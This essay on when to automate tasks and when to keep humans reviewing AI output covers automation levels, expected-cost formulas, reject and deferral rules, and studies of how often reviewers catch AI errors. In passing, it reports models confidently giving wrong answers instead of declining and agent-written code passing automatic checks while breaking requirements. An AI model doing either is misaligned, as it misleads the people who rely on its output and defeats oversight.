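# Which tasks to automate and which to keep in human hands: error costs, accountability and enjoyment

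## Levels of automation and the usual rule for choosing one

Function allocation, or task allocation, is the division of work between people and machines. Psychologists and engineers began to study it around 1950, in aviation. The same problem now comes up wherever an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do work that a person used to do, such as writing letters, reading scans or sorting complaints. Automation means that the AI does a task, or a step of it, in place of a person. Augmentation means that the AI helps a person who still does the task or decides its outcome. There are several arrangements between a person working alone and a machine working alone. Researchers rank them as levels of automation, according to how the person and the machine divide the deciding and the acting.

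Designers often choose a level of automation by rule of thumb. They automate dull tasks in which a mistake does little harm, and keep people involved when people enjoy the work or the stakes are high. Stakes are the size of the harm if the task goes wrong, including whether anyone can undo it.

### One refund request at five levels

Suppose a customer asks a shop to refund a $60 kettle that arrived with a cracked lid. Somebody has to find the order, check the claim against the returns policy, choose between a refund, a replacement and a refusal, and then carry out the decision and reply. The table puts this job on a five-level scale of automation. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used the scale in *You Shall Not Pass!* to record how much independence software developers at Microsoft would give to AI. They adapted it from *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in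 Automation*, by Endsley and Kiris (1995).

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | The refund request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Employee | Employee | The employee reads the email, checks the order, settles the claim and replies without any AI. |
| 2. Decision support | Employee | Employee | The AI points out that the order is inside the returns window and suggests a refund. The employee decides, makes the payment and writes the reply. |
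| 3. Consensual | Employee | AI and employee | The AI drafts the reply and fills in the payment. Nothing leaves the shop until the employee approves it. |
| 4. Monitored | AI, subject to a veto | AI | The AI pays and replies. The employee can watch the cases go by and stop or reverse any of them. |
| 5. Full | AI | AI | The AI pays and replies, and no employee follows the case. |

Two of the steps between levels matter more than the others. One is the action boundary, between decision support and consensual automation, where the AI moves from suggesting to producing the work. Below this boundary, a wrong amount reaches the customer only if the employee types it, whereas above it the AI has already entered the amount and the employee has to notice the error.

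The decision boundary lies between consensual and monitored automation, where a person no longer has to approve an action but can still veto it. The employee's screen might look much the same at both levels, but if the employee is at lunch, the customer has to wait under consensual automation and gets the money anyway under monitored automation. For the task as a whole, augmentation also ends and automation begins at this boundary, since up to that point a person still decides the outcome.

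The monitored level covers a wide range of arrangements. An older ten-level scale, used by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in 2000, separates a computer that gives the person a set time to veto from one that acts first and then informs the person. At the next levels, the computer informs the person only on request, then decides for itself whether to inform them, and finally ignores them. In the kettle example, a half-hour hold on the payment and a right to reclaim the money the next week both count as vetoes, but reclaiming the money means sending the customer a second, much less pleasant email.

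### Different steps at different levels

The shop's accounts list answering the request as one task, but it involves several steps, which the shop can automate to different levels. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided what a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) explain in the textbook chapter *Automation* that these stages mirror a simple model of a human operator, who senses something, makes sense of it, chooses what to do and then responds.

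In the shop, gathering means pulling up the order, the delivery record and the customer's photograph. Analysis means estimating whether the photograph shows a crack and whether the order is within the returns window. Deciding means choosing between refund, replacement and refusal, and acting means making the payment and sending the email. A cautious shop might fully automate the gathering, let the AI do the analysis with an employee able to correct it, keep the decision at the consensual level, and make the payment automatically once the employee has approved it.

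Hornbæk and colleagues point out that a system that decides has to make assumptions about costs and values, whether or not anyone wrote them down. Estimating a 90 per cent probability that the photograph shows a cracked lid is analysis, but paying out at that probability is a decision. It makes sense only if refusing an honest customer is bad enough to justify occasionally paying a dishonest one. A shop that installs an "analysis" tool to sort requests into "pay" and "refuse" has automated part of the decision, perhaps without meaning to.

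The same distinction applies in aviation, where the stakes are higher. A system that recommends a way to avoid hitting the ground leaves the decision with the pilot, who can ignore the advice. If the system instead takes control when the pilot fails to act, it also takes over the decision, at least for those few seconds.

Choudhuri and colleagues considered the four-stage model but chose the single scale, because one level per task let them compare tasks as different as writing code and mentoring a colleague. That is a fair reason in a survey, but a single rating such as "refunds are at level 3" can hide differences between the steps of a task. When designing a system, it is usually better to apply the five levels to each step.

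### From what machines do better to what people want

Early research on function allocation compared the abilities of people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed 11 comparisons between people and the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, storing information briefly and erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list implies that a designer should give each function to whichever does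 it better.

Critics pointed out that the list leaves out motivation, job satisfaction and social values, and has no place for a task that people and machines both do well, or that neither does well. In 2002 Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected to the assumption that people and computers have fixed strengths that a designer can swap in and out, because introducing a machine changes what the people around it do. For instance, an employee who no longer reads complaints won't know which kettles crack. Fitts also came to doubt the list, and in 1962 called the attempt at one "trivial and somewhat misleading".

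De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions get automated. Judged that way, it does well, because routine work has gone to machines while diagnosis and planning have mostly stayed with people. But explaining what companies have automated doesn't show a designer what to automate next, let alone whether the companies chose well. The list is also out of date. In 2011, De Winter and Dodou could already point to machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning, and to computers that beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces. Current AI systems improvise, generalise from examples and recall facts across most subjects, so if people keep only the tasks they do better than machines, they will keep fewer each year.

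Hornbæk and colleagues describe two alternatives to comparing abilities, which are to automate everything a machine can do or to divide the work in whatever way costs least. Automating everything possible leaves people with whatever the designers found too hard or too expensive to automate, which tends to include catching the machine's mistakes. Minimising cost requires an accurate model of the costs, which designers seldom have. None of the three strategies guarantees that a person keeps final control.

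Intermediate levels were partly a response to that weakness. In the experiment behind the five-level scale, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's rules, and then made the program fail. People who had lost track of the situation took longer to decide what to do next. How far they lost track depended a great deal on how much control they had kept while the program was working. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) extended the idea to another control task, with intermediate levels as an alternative to giving each task wholly to either the person or the machine.

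All of this treats the division of work as a matter of performance. The question of what people want came from the design of consumer software. In a well-known debate published in 1997, Pattie Maes argued for software agents that learn a person's habits and act without waiting for instructions. Ben Shneiderman replied that people want to predict what a program will do and to feel in charge of it. They ended up agreeing that users should be able to control their agents directly. Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan later asked people which tasks they would delegate to AI, and grouped the reasons under motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. By 2026, Choudhuri and colleagues were leaving "can AI do it" to earlier research and studying whether AI should do it, and to what extent.

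### The rule in the People + AI Guidebook

The best-known practical version of the rule is in the *People + AI Guidebook*, a manual from Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) for teams that design AI products. One chapter helps teams choose between automating a task and augmenting the person who does it.

One reason to automate a task is that people lack the knowledge or ability to do it, or that a machine is far better suited to it, as with finding one value in a spreadsheet of thousands of rows. The lack can be temporary, as when a cook in a hurry uses the rice cooker's automatic setting on a weekday but makes sushi rice by hand at the weekend. The other reason is that the task is boring, repetitive, awkward or dangerous, as with checking spelling, or looking for a gas leak by smell, which a sensor can do instead. Google PAIR adds that automation works best where the people who now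 do the task agree on the correct way to do it.

For augmentation the guidebook gives four conditions:

- People enjoy the task. Someone who loves writing music probably does not want an AI to write the whole piece, though they may welcome a tool that helps along the way.
- Personal responsibility for the outcome is required or important. A favour to a friend means something because it costs time and effort, and nobody feels that way about paying a road toll.
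- The stakes are high, whether physical, emotional or financial. Pilots, doctors and police officers often want to stay in control, or have to.
- Preferences are hard to put into words, as when someone can picture how a room should look but cannot describe it.

A team judges automation by efficiency, safety and the tedium it removes, and augmentation by how much people enjoy the task, how much control and responsibility they have, and how much more they can do. These measures are sensible, but a team that has already decided to automate will mostly collect the ones that make automation look good.

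In the chapter, a task can be partly automated. In its T-shirt example, software automatically resizes the artwork and finds matching colours to help a person design the shirt. The task as a whole is augmented, even though these small steps are automated, much like the refund at the consensual level. Even when a team automates a task, Google PAIR wants there to "almost always" be an option for human oversight, such as a way to preview, test, edit or undo what the AI has done.

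### Three meanings of "in the loop"

Google PAIR calls that option "human-in-the-loop", a looser use of the phrase than many others. An undo button satisfies it even if nobody ever presses it. De Winter and Dodou follow an older meaning from control engineering, in which the person is a working part of the control system, like a pilot with a hand on the stick, rather than a supervisor directing a machine that does the controlling. Endsley and Kiris use "out of the loop" to describe a state of mind in which the operator no longer knows what the system is doing.

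Here, a human is in the loop if the AI's output takes effect only after a person approves it (the consensual level). A human is on the loop if the AI acts by default and a person can stop or reverse it (the monitored level), so an undo button puts a person on the loop. Both terms describe what the arrangement permits, and neither guarantees that the person pays attention. An employee who approves 400 refunds a day without reading them is in the loop by this definition but out of the loop in Endsley and Kiris's sense.

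### Grading AI agents by the user's role

AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools, make the levels harder to apply, because an agent that works for an hour may take hundreds of small decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, approaches the problem from the user's side, with five roles:

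- As an **operator**, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- As a **collaborator**, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any point.
- As a **consultant**, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent leads.
- As an **approver**, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take an action that requires consent.
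- As an **observer**, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency stop, and nothing else.

These roles do not match the five levels in the table, even though both schemes run from one to five. A shop that makes its employee an approver might tell the agent to ask before any refund above $200. This puts a human in the loop for a $500 coffee machine but not for the kettle, where having a human on the loop depends on whether anyone can reverse the payment. An approver's role can therefore span several levels, depending on which actions the shop has marked as needing consent. A refund limit is easy to set, but it is much harder to specify in advance that the agent should stop before sending an email that implies the customer is lying. The essay lists recognising consequential actions among its unsolved problems.

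The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Autonomy here means the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision has a lot. If that is right, a better model alone is not a reason for a shop to move its refunds up a level of autonomy.

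An agent's level of automation is only partly separate from its capability. A developer can hold a capable agent at a low level. Setting a weak agent to a high level is just as easy technically, but the agent will do bad work. The essay's proposed test for assigning levels also depends on capability. The tester first runs the agent with no help, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The less help the agent needs, the higher the level it receives. This test measures how much independence an agent can handle, which can differ from how much its developer chose to allow. Capability limits which levels are worth considering, but choosing among them requires some other basis.

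### What the rule leaves unexplained

The guidebook's rule is one possible basis for choosing a level of automation, and it probably works well for many everyday products. However, it lists features with little explanation of why each should count.

High stakes seem to call for a person, but a person reduces the harm only by noticing the AI's errors. If an employee approves every $2,000 refund that appears on the screen, the company pays a salary and customers wait longer, but the same mistakes get through. The guidebook calls AI a poor fit when the harm from errors outweighs the benefit of a slightly higher success rate, as with a navigation app that sends drivers off-road to save a few seconds. It also explains that people often give up control over song recommendations because the chance to discover something outweighs the small harm of a bad suggestion. Both passages weigh the harm from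 errors against a benefit, but neither considers how many of those errors a person in control would catch.

Repetition can also favor automation for more than one reason. A task that comes up a thousand times a day bores people. Checking each case may also cost more than the errors would, which could be true even of work that nobody finds boring. Personal responsibility might matter because people who have to answer for a result take more care, or because someone ought to answer for it even if the extra care changes nothing. Enjoyment may have no bearing on errors.

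Without reasons, we can't weigh the features against each other when they conflict, which they often do. Under the rule, dangerous tasks go to automation and high-stakes tasks go to augmentation, yet most dangerous work has high stakes. For the gas leak, splitting the task into steps resolves the conflict, because the sensor can detect the leak and a person can decide whether to clear the building. Splitting doesn't help when two features of the same step conflict. The rule also implies that people should hand over a task they lack the knowledge to do, but stay in control of it if the stakes are high. Without that knowledge, they may be unable to judge whether the AI did the task properly.

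Google PAIR writes for product teams, and in most of its examples the person who does the task, and enjoys it or not, also lives with the result. In the shop, three different people are involved. The employee may like sorting out customers' problems, the owner pays for the time it takes, and the customer is harmed if a claim is wrongly refused. Suppose the AI also judges claims more accurately than the employee does. The employee's enjoyment is then a reason to keep the work in human hands, and the customer's interest is a reason to hand it over. The size of the claim could favor either choice, depending on how many of the AI's errors the employee would catch.

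## Why repetitive, low-harm tasks can run without a check

Whether a person should check an AI's output depends on how often the AI errs, how much an error costs, how many errors the reviewer catches and how much the reviewer's time costs. Expected cost, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, puts these on one scale.

### The cost and benefit of one review

Suppose the AI gets a case wrong with probability p, and an uncorrected error causes a loss of L. If nobody checks, the average loss per case is p·L.

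A reviewer costs c per case and catches a share d of the errors, called the catch rate. The missed errors still cause an average loss of p·(1 − d)·L per case. The reviewer also overturns each correct output with probability f, which causes a loss M. Since a share 1 − p of outputs are correct, this adds (1 − p)·f·M to the average loss.

A review pays when the total cost with a reviewer is lower than p·L, which simplifies to:

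p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

The left side is the average harm a review prevents, and the right side combines the working time it takes with the good outputs it spoils. The stakes enter only through L and M, and the formula multiplies L by the probability that the AI errs and the probability that the reviewer notices. If either probability is close to zero, a review prevents little harm, however high the stakes are.

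Here are two invented cases, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Coding an invoice | Medication decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI errs (p) | 2% | 2% |
| Loss if the error stands (L) | $5 | $50,000 |
| Catch rate (d) | 80% | 80% |
| Cost of one review (c) | $1 | $40 |
| Chance of overturning a correct output (f) | 0 | 1% |
| Loss from overturning it (M) | none | $1,000 |
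| **Average harm prevented by a review** | **$0.08** | **$800** |
| **Average full cost of a review** | **$1.00** | **$49.80** |

Coding an invoice means assigning it to an account, such as travel or office supplies. Correcting a mistake later takes $5 of a bookkeeper's time. If 2% of invoices are miscoded and a reviewer catches 80% of those mistakes, each $1 review saves an average of 8 cents. A perfect reviewer would save only 10 cents, so more careful checking can't make review worthwhile. At these error and catch rates, a mistake would have to cost more than $62.50 for a review to save money.

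In the medication case, the AI recommends a drug and a dose, and a pharmacist checks the recommendation. The AI errs as often as it does with invoices, but here a review prevents $800 of harm and costs $49.80. A pharmacist who caught every error would prevent $1,000 of harm, so the review is no longer worth its cost if the pharmacist catches fewer than about 5 per cent of errors. The same is true if the AI improves to less than about one error in 800 decisions.

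At a 2 per cent error rate, the reviewer sees 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so overturning even a small share of the correct ones can do more harm than the review prevents. If replacing a correct drug with a wrong one does as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place, even a free review makes matters worse once the pharmacist overturns more than about 1.6 per cent of correct recommendations.

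### Doing the task without AI

The inequality compares a checked AI with an unchecked one, and a person doing the whole task is a third option. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bookkeeper codes an invoice for $3 and errs 2 per cent of the time, while a doctor makes the medication decision for $100 and errs 1 per cent of the time. Ignoring the price of running the AI, the average cost per case, including the harm from errors, is:

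| | Coding an invoice | Medication decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| AI with a reviewer | $1.02 | $249.80 |
| Person alone | $3.10 | $600 |

For the medication decision, the AI with a reviewer is the cheapest option if the pharmacist catches 80 per cent of the errors. If the pharmacist catches only 30 per cent, this option costs $749.80, which is still less than the AI alone but more than the doctor working without AI. In this example, a reviewer needs to catch only 5 per cent of errors for the AI with review to cost less than the AI alone, but about 45 per cent for it to cost less than the doctor without AI. A hospital that only compares the AI with and without review could add a reviewer, see the harm fall and still be worse off than before it bought the AI.

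### What repetition adds

Repetition matters mainly because it lets a firm measure p. Volume alone doesn't change how the cost of review compares with the savings. Reviewing 10,000 invoices a month costs $10,000 and saves $800, the same ratio as reviewing one.

A bookkeeper who checks 1,000 randomly chosen invoices and finds 20 mistakes can be fairly confident that the error rate is between 1 and 3 per cent. If a task comes up only 30 times a year, a full year of correct outputs is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. A hospital would need about 2,400 correct medication decisions in a row to show that the AI errs less than once in 800.

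Sampling is also cheap. Checking one invoice in a hundred costs a cent per invoice and shows over time whether the error rate is rising. Google PAIR recommends a similar check on the system as a whole. In its example of an app for runners, the team agrees to inspect the model if users reject more than 20 per cent of its suggested playlists and routes, so nobody has to approve each playlist.

Tasks are better suited to automation when people agree on the correct way to do them, partly because errors can be measured only if people agree on what counts as a mistake. Two bookkeepers will usually put a train ticket in the same account, but managers may well disagree about whether a letter of condolence is too formal. Even experts' answer keys contain errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had experts re-grade leading physics tests for AI and found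 broken evaluations, as well as models scoring close to the maximum. A firm that measures its AI against a faulty key will overestimate p and pay for reviews it doesn't need.

When cases arrive faster than reviewers can check them, each new case delays the ones behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) includes this delay in its model of a language model backed by human experts. When the experts finish at most one case per time step, the total waiting time grows roughly with the square of the backlog, so clearing 20 cases involves almost four times as much waiting as clearing 10. If the same people check both trivial and serious cases, every trivial case they check makes the serious ones wait longer.

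### Errors that someone can undo

L is the loss if an error stands, but many errors are later corrected. Suppose the shop in the kettle example sometimes pays a $60 refund to the wrong customer. If it recovers half of these payments, spending $5 on each recovery, the average loss per error falls from $60 to $32.50 (these figures are also invented). A lower average loss makes it less worthwhile to review refunds in advance.

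An error can be undone only if someone notices it and there is a way to reverse it, and the people affected report some errors more than others. Customers will often complain when the AI wrongly refuses a claim, but they may keep quiet when they receive $60 by mistake. A shop that relies on complaints will therefore mostly correct the errors that hurt its customers and miss those that hurt the shop. That may be a decent outcome, but the shop shouldn't take a lack of complaints about overpayments as evidence that there were none.

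Reversibility also affects when a check has to happen. If an employee can take back a payment the next morning, a human on the loop is enough, and reviewing one list later is easier than approving each payment while a customer waits. A check the next morning can't help a patient who has already swallowed the wrong tablet, but a pharmacy that holds each prescription for an hour can easily fix an error during that hour. This is a reason for an AI agent that performs many actions in one job to ask for approval only before the actions that nobody can undo.

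### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

When the average error rate is 2 per cent, most of the errors may come from a few hard cases. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 invoices are smudged or unusual and the AI gets half of them wrong, while it makes only 50 mistakes in the other 9,700. Reviewing all 10,000 invoices loses money, but reviewing just the 300 costs $300 and saves $600 if reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors.

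To pick out those invoices, the AI needs a confidence score, q, for each output. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that of all the outputs with a score of 90 per cent, nine in ten are correct. With a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and never overturns a correct output, a review prevents an average loss of (1 − q)·L. It pays when that exceeds c, which means reviewing a case when:

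q < 1 − c/L

This is Chow's rule. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can decline to classify an item, and showed how the error rate trades off against the share of items declined. For the invoices, c/L is one fifth, so the AI should send any invoice for review if its confidence is below 80 per cent. For the medication decision, the threshold is 99.92 per cent. With the imperfect pharmacist from the table, it drops to about 99.88 per cent, because the review prevents less and costs more.

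The rule works without a precise score. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with the same ratio of one fifth. Once an answer is known to be more than 80 per cent likely to be right, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88 or 96. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the review cost vary from case to case, as it would if some invoices were in a language that only one employee reads. In the more general form in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), a system declines to answer when its expected loss reaches the cost of declining. This allows for errors of different sizes, such as payments that are wrong by $3 or by $3,000.

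A miscalibrated score is a more serious problem because it can put cases on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of item and reports better results on remote-sensing images. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) also advises against Chow's rule when a system estimates its confidence from data, as nearly every working system does. The rule still shows how the threshold should move with the costs, but a firm has to check the scores against real outcomes before relying on a figure like 99.92 per cent.

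### Learning to defer

Chow's rule sends a doubtful case to a person whether or not that person would do any better. In "learning to defer", a system learns both to answer and to judge when a particular expert should answer instead. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea from Chow's earliest work, in 1957, to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, who modelled what happens after the system declines to answer.

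The basic version of learning to defer treats all errors as equally bad and adds no penalty for using the expert's time. The best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right about the case. Suppose an X-ray is so blurred that the AI has a 60 per cent chance of reading it correctly and the radiologist 55 per cent. Chow's rule with an 80 per cent threshold would send it to the radiologist, while a system that had learned to defer would leave it to the AI.

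To train such a system, developers need the input, the correct answer and the expert's own answer for each past case. A method that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020 adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct answer on every case, and raises the score of "defer" only on cases that the expert got right. In use, the system picks whichever option scores highest. The expert decides deferred cases without a draft from the AI to approve or correct. Learning to defer therefore leaves each case entirely to either the system or the expert.

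People's accuracy also changes over a day, which a fixed policy ignores. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases correctly cleared fell from about 83 per cent in the early morning to 72 per cent in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert got recent deferred cases right and defers less when accuracy drops. It consistently beat standard learning to defer on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, though the ones for everyday images followed the accuracy of real annotators over time.

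Saketos and colleagues apply deferral to language models. In the main version of their set-up, the model answers each query several times, and the system measures confidence by how many of the answers agree. It then either releases the answer or queues the query for an expert, who is always right. The policy with the lowest overall cost is Chow's rule with a moving threshold. The system defers when the model's accuracy at that level of agreement is below 1 − k/L, where L is the cost of a wrong answer and k is the full cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. A longer queue raises k and lowers the threshold, so the system releases some answers that it would have sent to an expert if the queue were shorter. Customers might be surprised that the standard of checking depends on the length of the queue.

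The system must also learn how accurate the model is at each level of agreement, and it learns only from the queries it defers, because nobody checks the answers it releases. If a few early successes make one level look reliable, the system may stop deferring those queries and never get the expert answers that would correct its estimate. To avoid this, the researchers' algorithm uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence so far. It sends many queries to experts at first, then fewer as evidence builds up. The researchers proved that its average extra loss, compared with a system that knows the accuracies from the start, shrinks towards zero as queries accumulate.

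They also tested the algorithm on mathematical and medical questions with Qwen, a family of open language models. On the medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts kept pace with the queries, but it was essential when they fell behind. The proof covers a model whose accuracy at each level of agreement stays constant, so a firm that switches to a new model has to start learning again.

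### Guessing and inconsistency in current models

Sending only doubtful cases to a person works if the AI shows doubt when it is likely to be wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures something close to this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and business (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A model loses points for a wrong answer but not for declining to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly, which also include those it answers partially or not at all.

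The rate varies widely between leading models. In October 2026 it was 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 per cent and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 per cent.

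A model with a rate of 59 per cent can get far fewer than 59 per cent of the questions wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the current table in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, answers 79 per cent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable gets about 12 per cent wrong and leaves about 9 per cent unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its high setting, answers 58 per cent correctly, gets about 5 per cent wrong and leaves about 37 per cent unanswered or partly answered. Fable gives many more correct answers than Gemini, but also more than twice as many wrong ones.

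Which model is better for unchecked work depends on how much an error costs compared with a review. Suppose a perfect reviewer handles every question that a model leaves unanswered, and nobody checks the rest. On these figures, Claude Fable 5.2 is cheaper until an error costs about four times as much as a review, and Gemini 4 Carbon is cheaper above that. A firm that buys the model with the most correct answers may therefore be choosing badly for tasks where errors are expensive.

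These are hard factual questions, and the firm has removed those that had become too easy, so the results don't show how often a model would miscode an invoice. They also don't rule out other signs of uncertainty. A model that guesses may give different answers when asked the same question again, and the agreement measure that Saketos and colleagues use would detect that. But a firm using the models that guess most can't assume an answer is right just because the model gave one.

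Easy questions are a better guide to routine work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can handle, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 2 to 4 per cent wrong on a single try, close to the 2 per cent error rate in the invented cases. This probably overstates how often they fail on ordinary easy tasks, because the researchers built the test from prompts that at least one of five earlier models had failed.

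The prompts come in families of four close variants. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across the variants and repeated tries, the top five models averaged 85.8 per cent. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, with 92.4 per cent. A few successful trials on similar cases are therefore weak evidence that a model will handle the next one. But when a model needed only one success in four tries, the same five scored 100 per cent, so their failures were mostly lapses in things they could do. Running a case several times and comparing the answers should expose many such lapses, using a few more model runs instead of a person's time.

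Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. For a bookkeeper, processing an invoice from a data file may therefore have a very different error rate from processing one from a photograph of a crumpled receipt, even if a list of duties treats them as the same task.

### Where the calculation fails

To use the inequality, a firm needs a value for p, and often it has only a guess. Published figures are an unreliable substitute for the firm's own measurements. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI raised some of Astra's published results and kept changing others after the launch. Error rates also change between versions, sometimes for the worse. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the hallucination rate rose from 50 to 59 per cent, even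 though the overall score on Artificial Analysis' main index went up by five points. A sensible response is to review every case at first, review fewer as evidence accumulates, and increase review again whenever the model changes.

Errors may also share a cause. A clerk who misreads a supplier's new invoice format gets only their own invoices wrong until a colleague notices, but an AI may make the same mistake on every invoice from that supplier, at every branch. The error rate over several years might still average 2 per cent, but the errors would come thousands at a time. Losses can then grow faster than the number of errors, since one miscoded invoice is a nuisance but 5,000 can make a tax return wrong. A shared cause also makes catching the first error far more valuable. If each error costs $5, a reviewer who spots a fault that would have affected the next 1,000 invoices saves $5,000.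 This is a strong argument for sampling even the dullest automated task, though not for reviewing every case.

Rare catastrophes are harder to deal with. Suppose that each time an agent tidies a database, it has a one in ten million chance of destroying records worth $100 million. The expected loss is $10 per run, so a $40 review isn't worth its cost. But the firm would need about 30 million runs without a disaster to show that the probability is that low. If the probability is actually one in a million, the expected loss is $100, and a reviewer who catches most such errors is worth having. Expected loss also treats a loss that bankrupts the firm as equivalent to many small losses with the same total. It is usually better to limit the possible damage, for example by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach, than to argue about the probability.

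Some harms, such as a patient's injury, have no price, so people will disagree about the $50,000 used in the medication case. It can help to work out how small the loss would have to be for the answer to change. Here, a review is worthwhile if an error counts for more than about $3,100, so people who disagree widely about the value of an injury can still agree on the review. This doesn't always work. If an AI sorts applications for social housing, a wrong refusal may leave a family without a home and feeling that nobody listened, and there may be no minimum figure low enough for everyone to accept. A person's involvement may also matter for reasons other than preventing losses, such as having someone who can answer for the decision.

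Finally, the inequality adds up everyone's losses, but a firm deciding whether to pay for reviewers may count only its own, so a task it describes as low-harm may still harm other people. If the clinic in the medication case bears less than about 6 per cent of the harm from an error but pays the whole cost of the review, it saves money by dropping a check that gains $800 for $49.80. The shop has even less reason to pay for a check, because a wrongly refused refund costs the customer $60 and leaves the shop $60 better off, at least until the customer complains or goes elsewhere.

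## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

The 80 per cent catch rate in the invoice and medication examples was an assumption, and measured rates are often much lower. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write small Python functions with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 per cent of these tasks in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions turned out.

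In 79 per cent of the tasks where the defect got through, participants rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore can't learn what share of errors its reviewers catch by asking them how sure they are.

Human detection rates are lower still in some laboratory work. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports three experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. The person detected 12 per cent of one group of agents' errors in the first two experiments and 26 per cent in the third, partly because the agents caught many errors themselves. The agents mostly found problems in code and logs, while the person could judge whether a result made physical sense.

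### A duller job than the one it replaced

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago in process industries such as chemicals and power. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, traced it to how they divided work between operators and machines. An engineer who thinks operators are unreliable automates everything possible, which leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Watching is duller than operating, and the operator no longer gets the practice needed to take over. Bainbridge called such a job "very boring but very responsible". At one plant, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

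Human review complicates the rule that dull tasks should go to machines. If a shop automates its refund emails but has an employee approve each one, the employee now reads dull emails instead of writing them. Automation removes the tedium only if nobody has to check the emails, which is reasonable when errors do little harm.

Companies usually automate a decision because a machine makes it better or faster, so Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking a person to confirm that the machine was right. The person can't repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the answer seems acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear why a person's judgment should determine whether the machine's answer is accepted.

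### Fading attention and rare errors

People who watch for rare events miss more of them as time passes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace it to laboratory studies that Mackworth began in 1948. Bainbridge drew on that work to put the limit of effective watching at about half an hour, even for a highly motivated person. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically occurs in the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15. An experiment cited in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* found a 15 per cent drop in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count the decrement among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause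 is still disputed.

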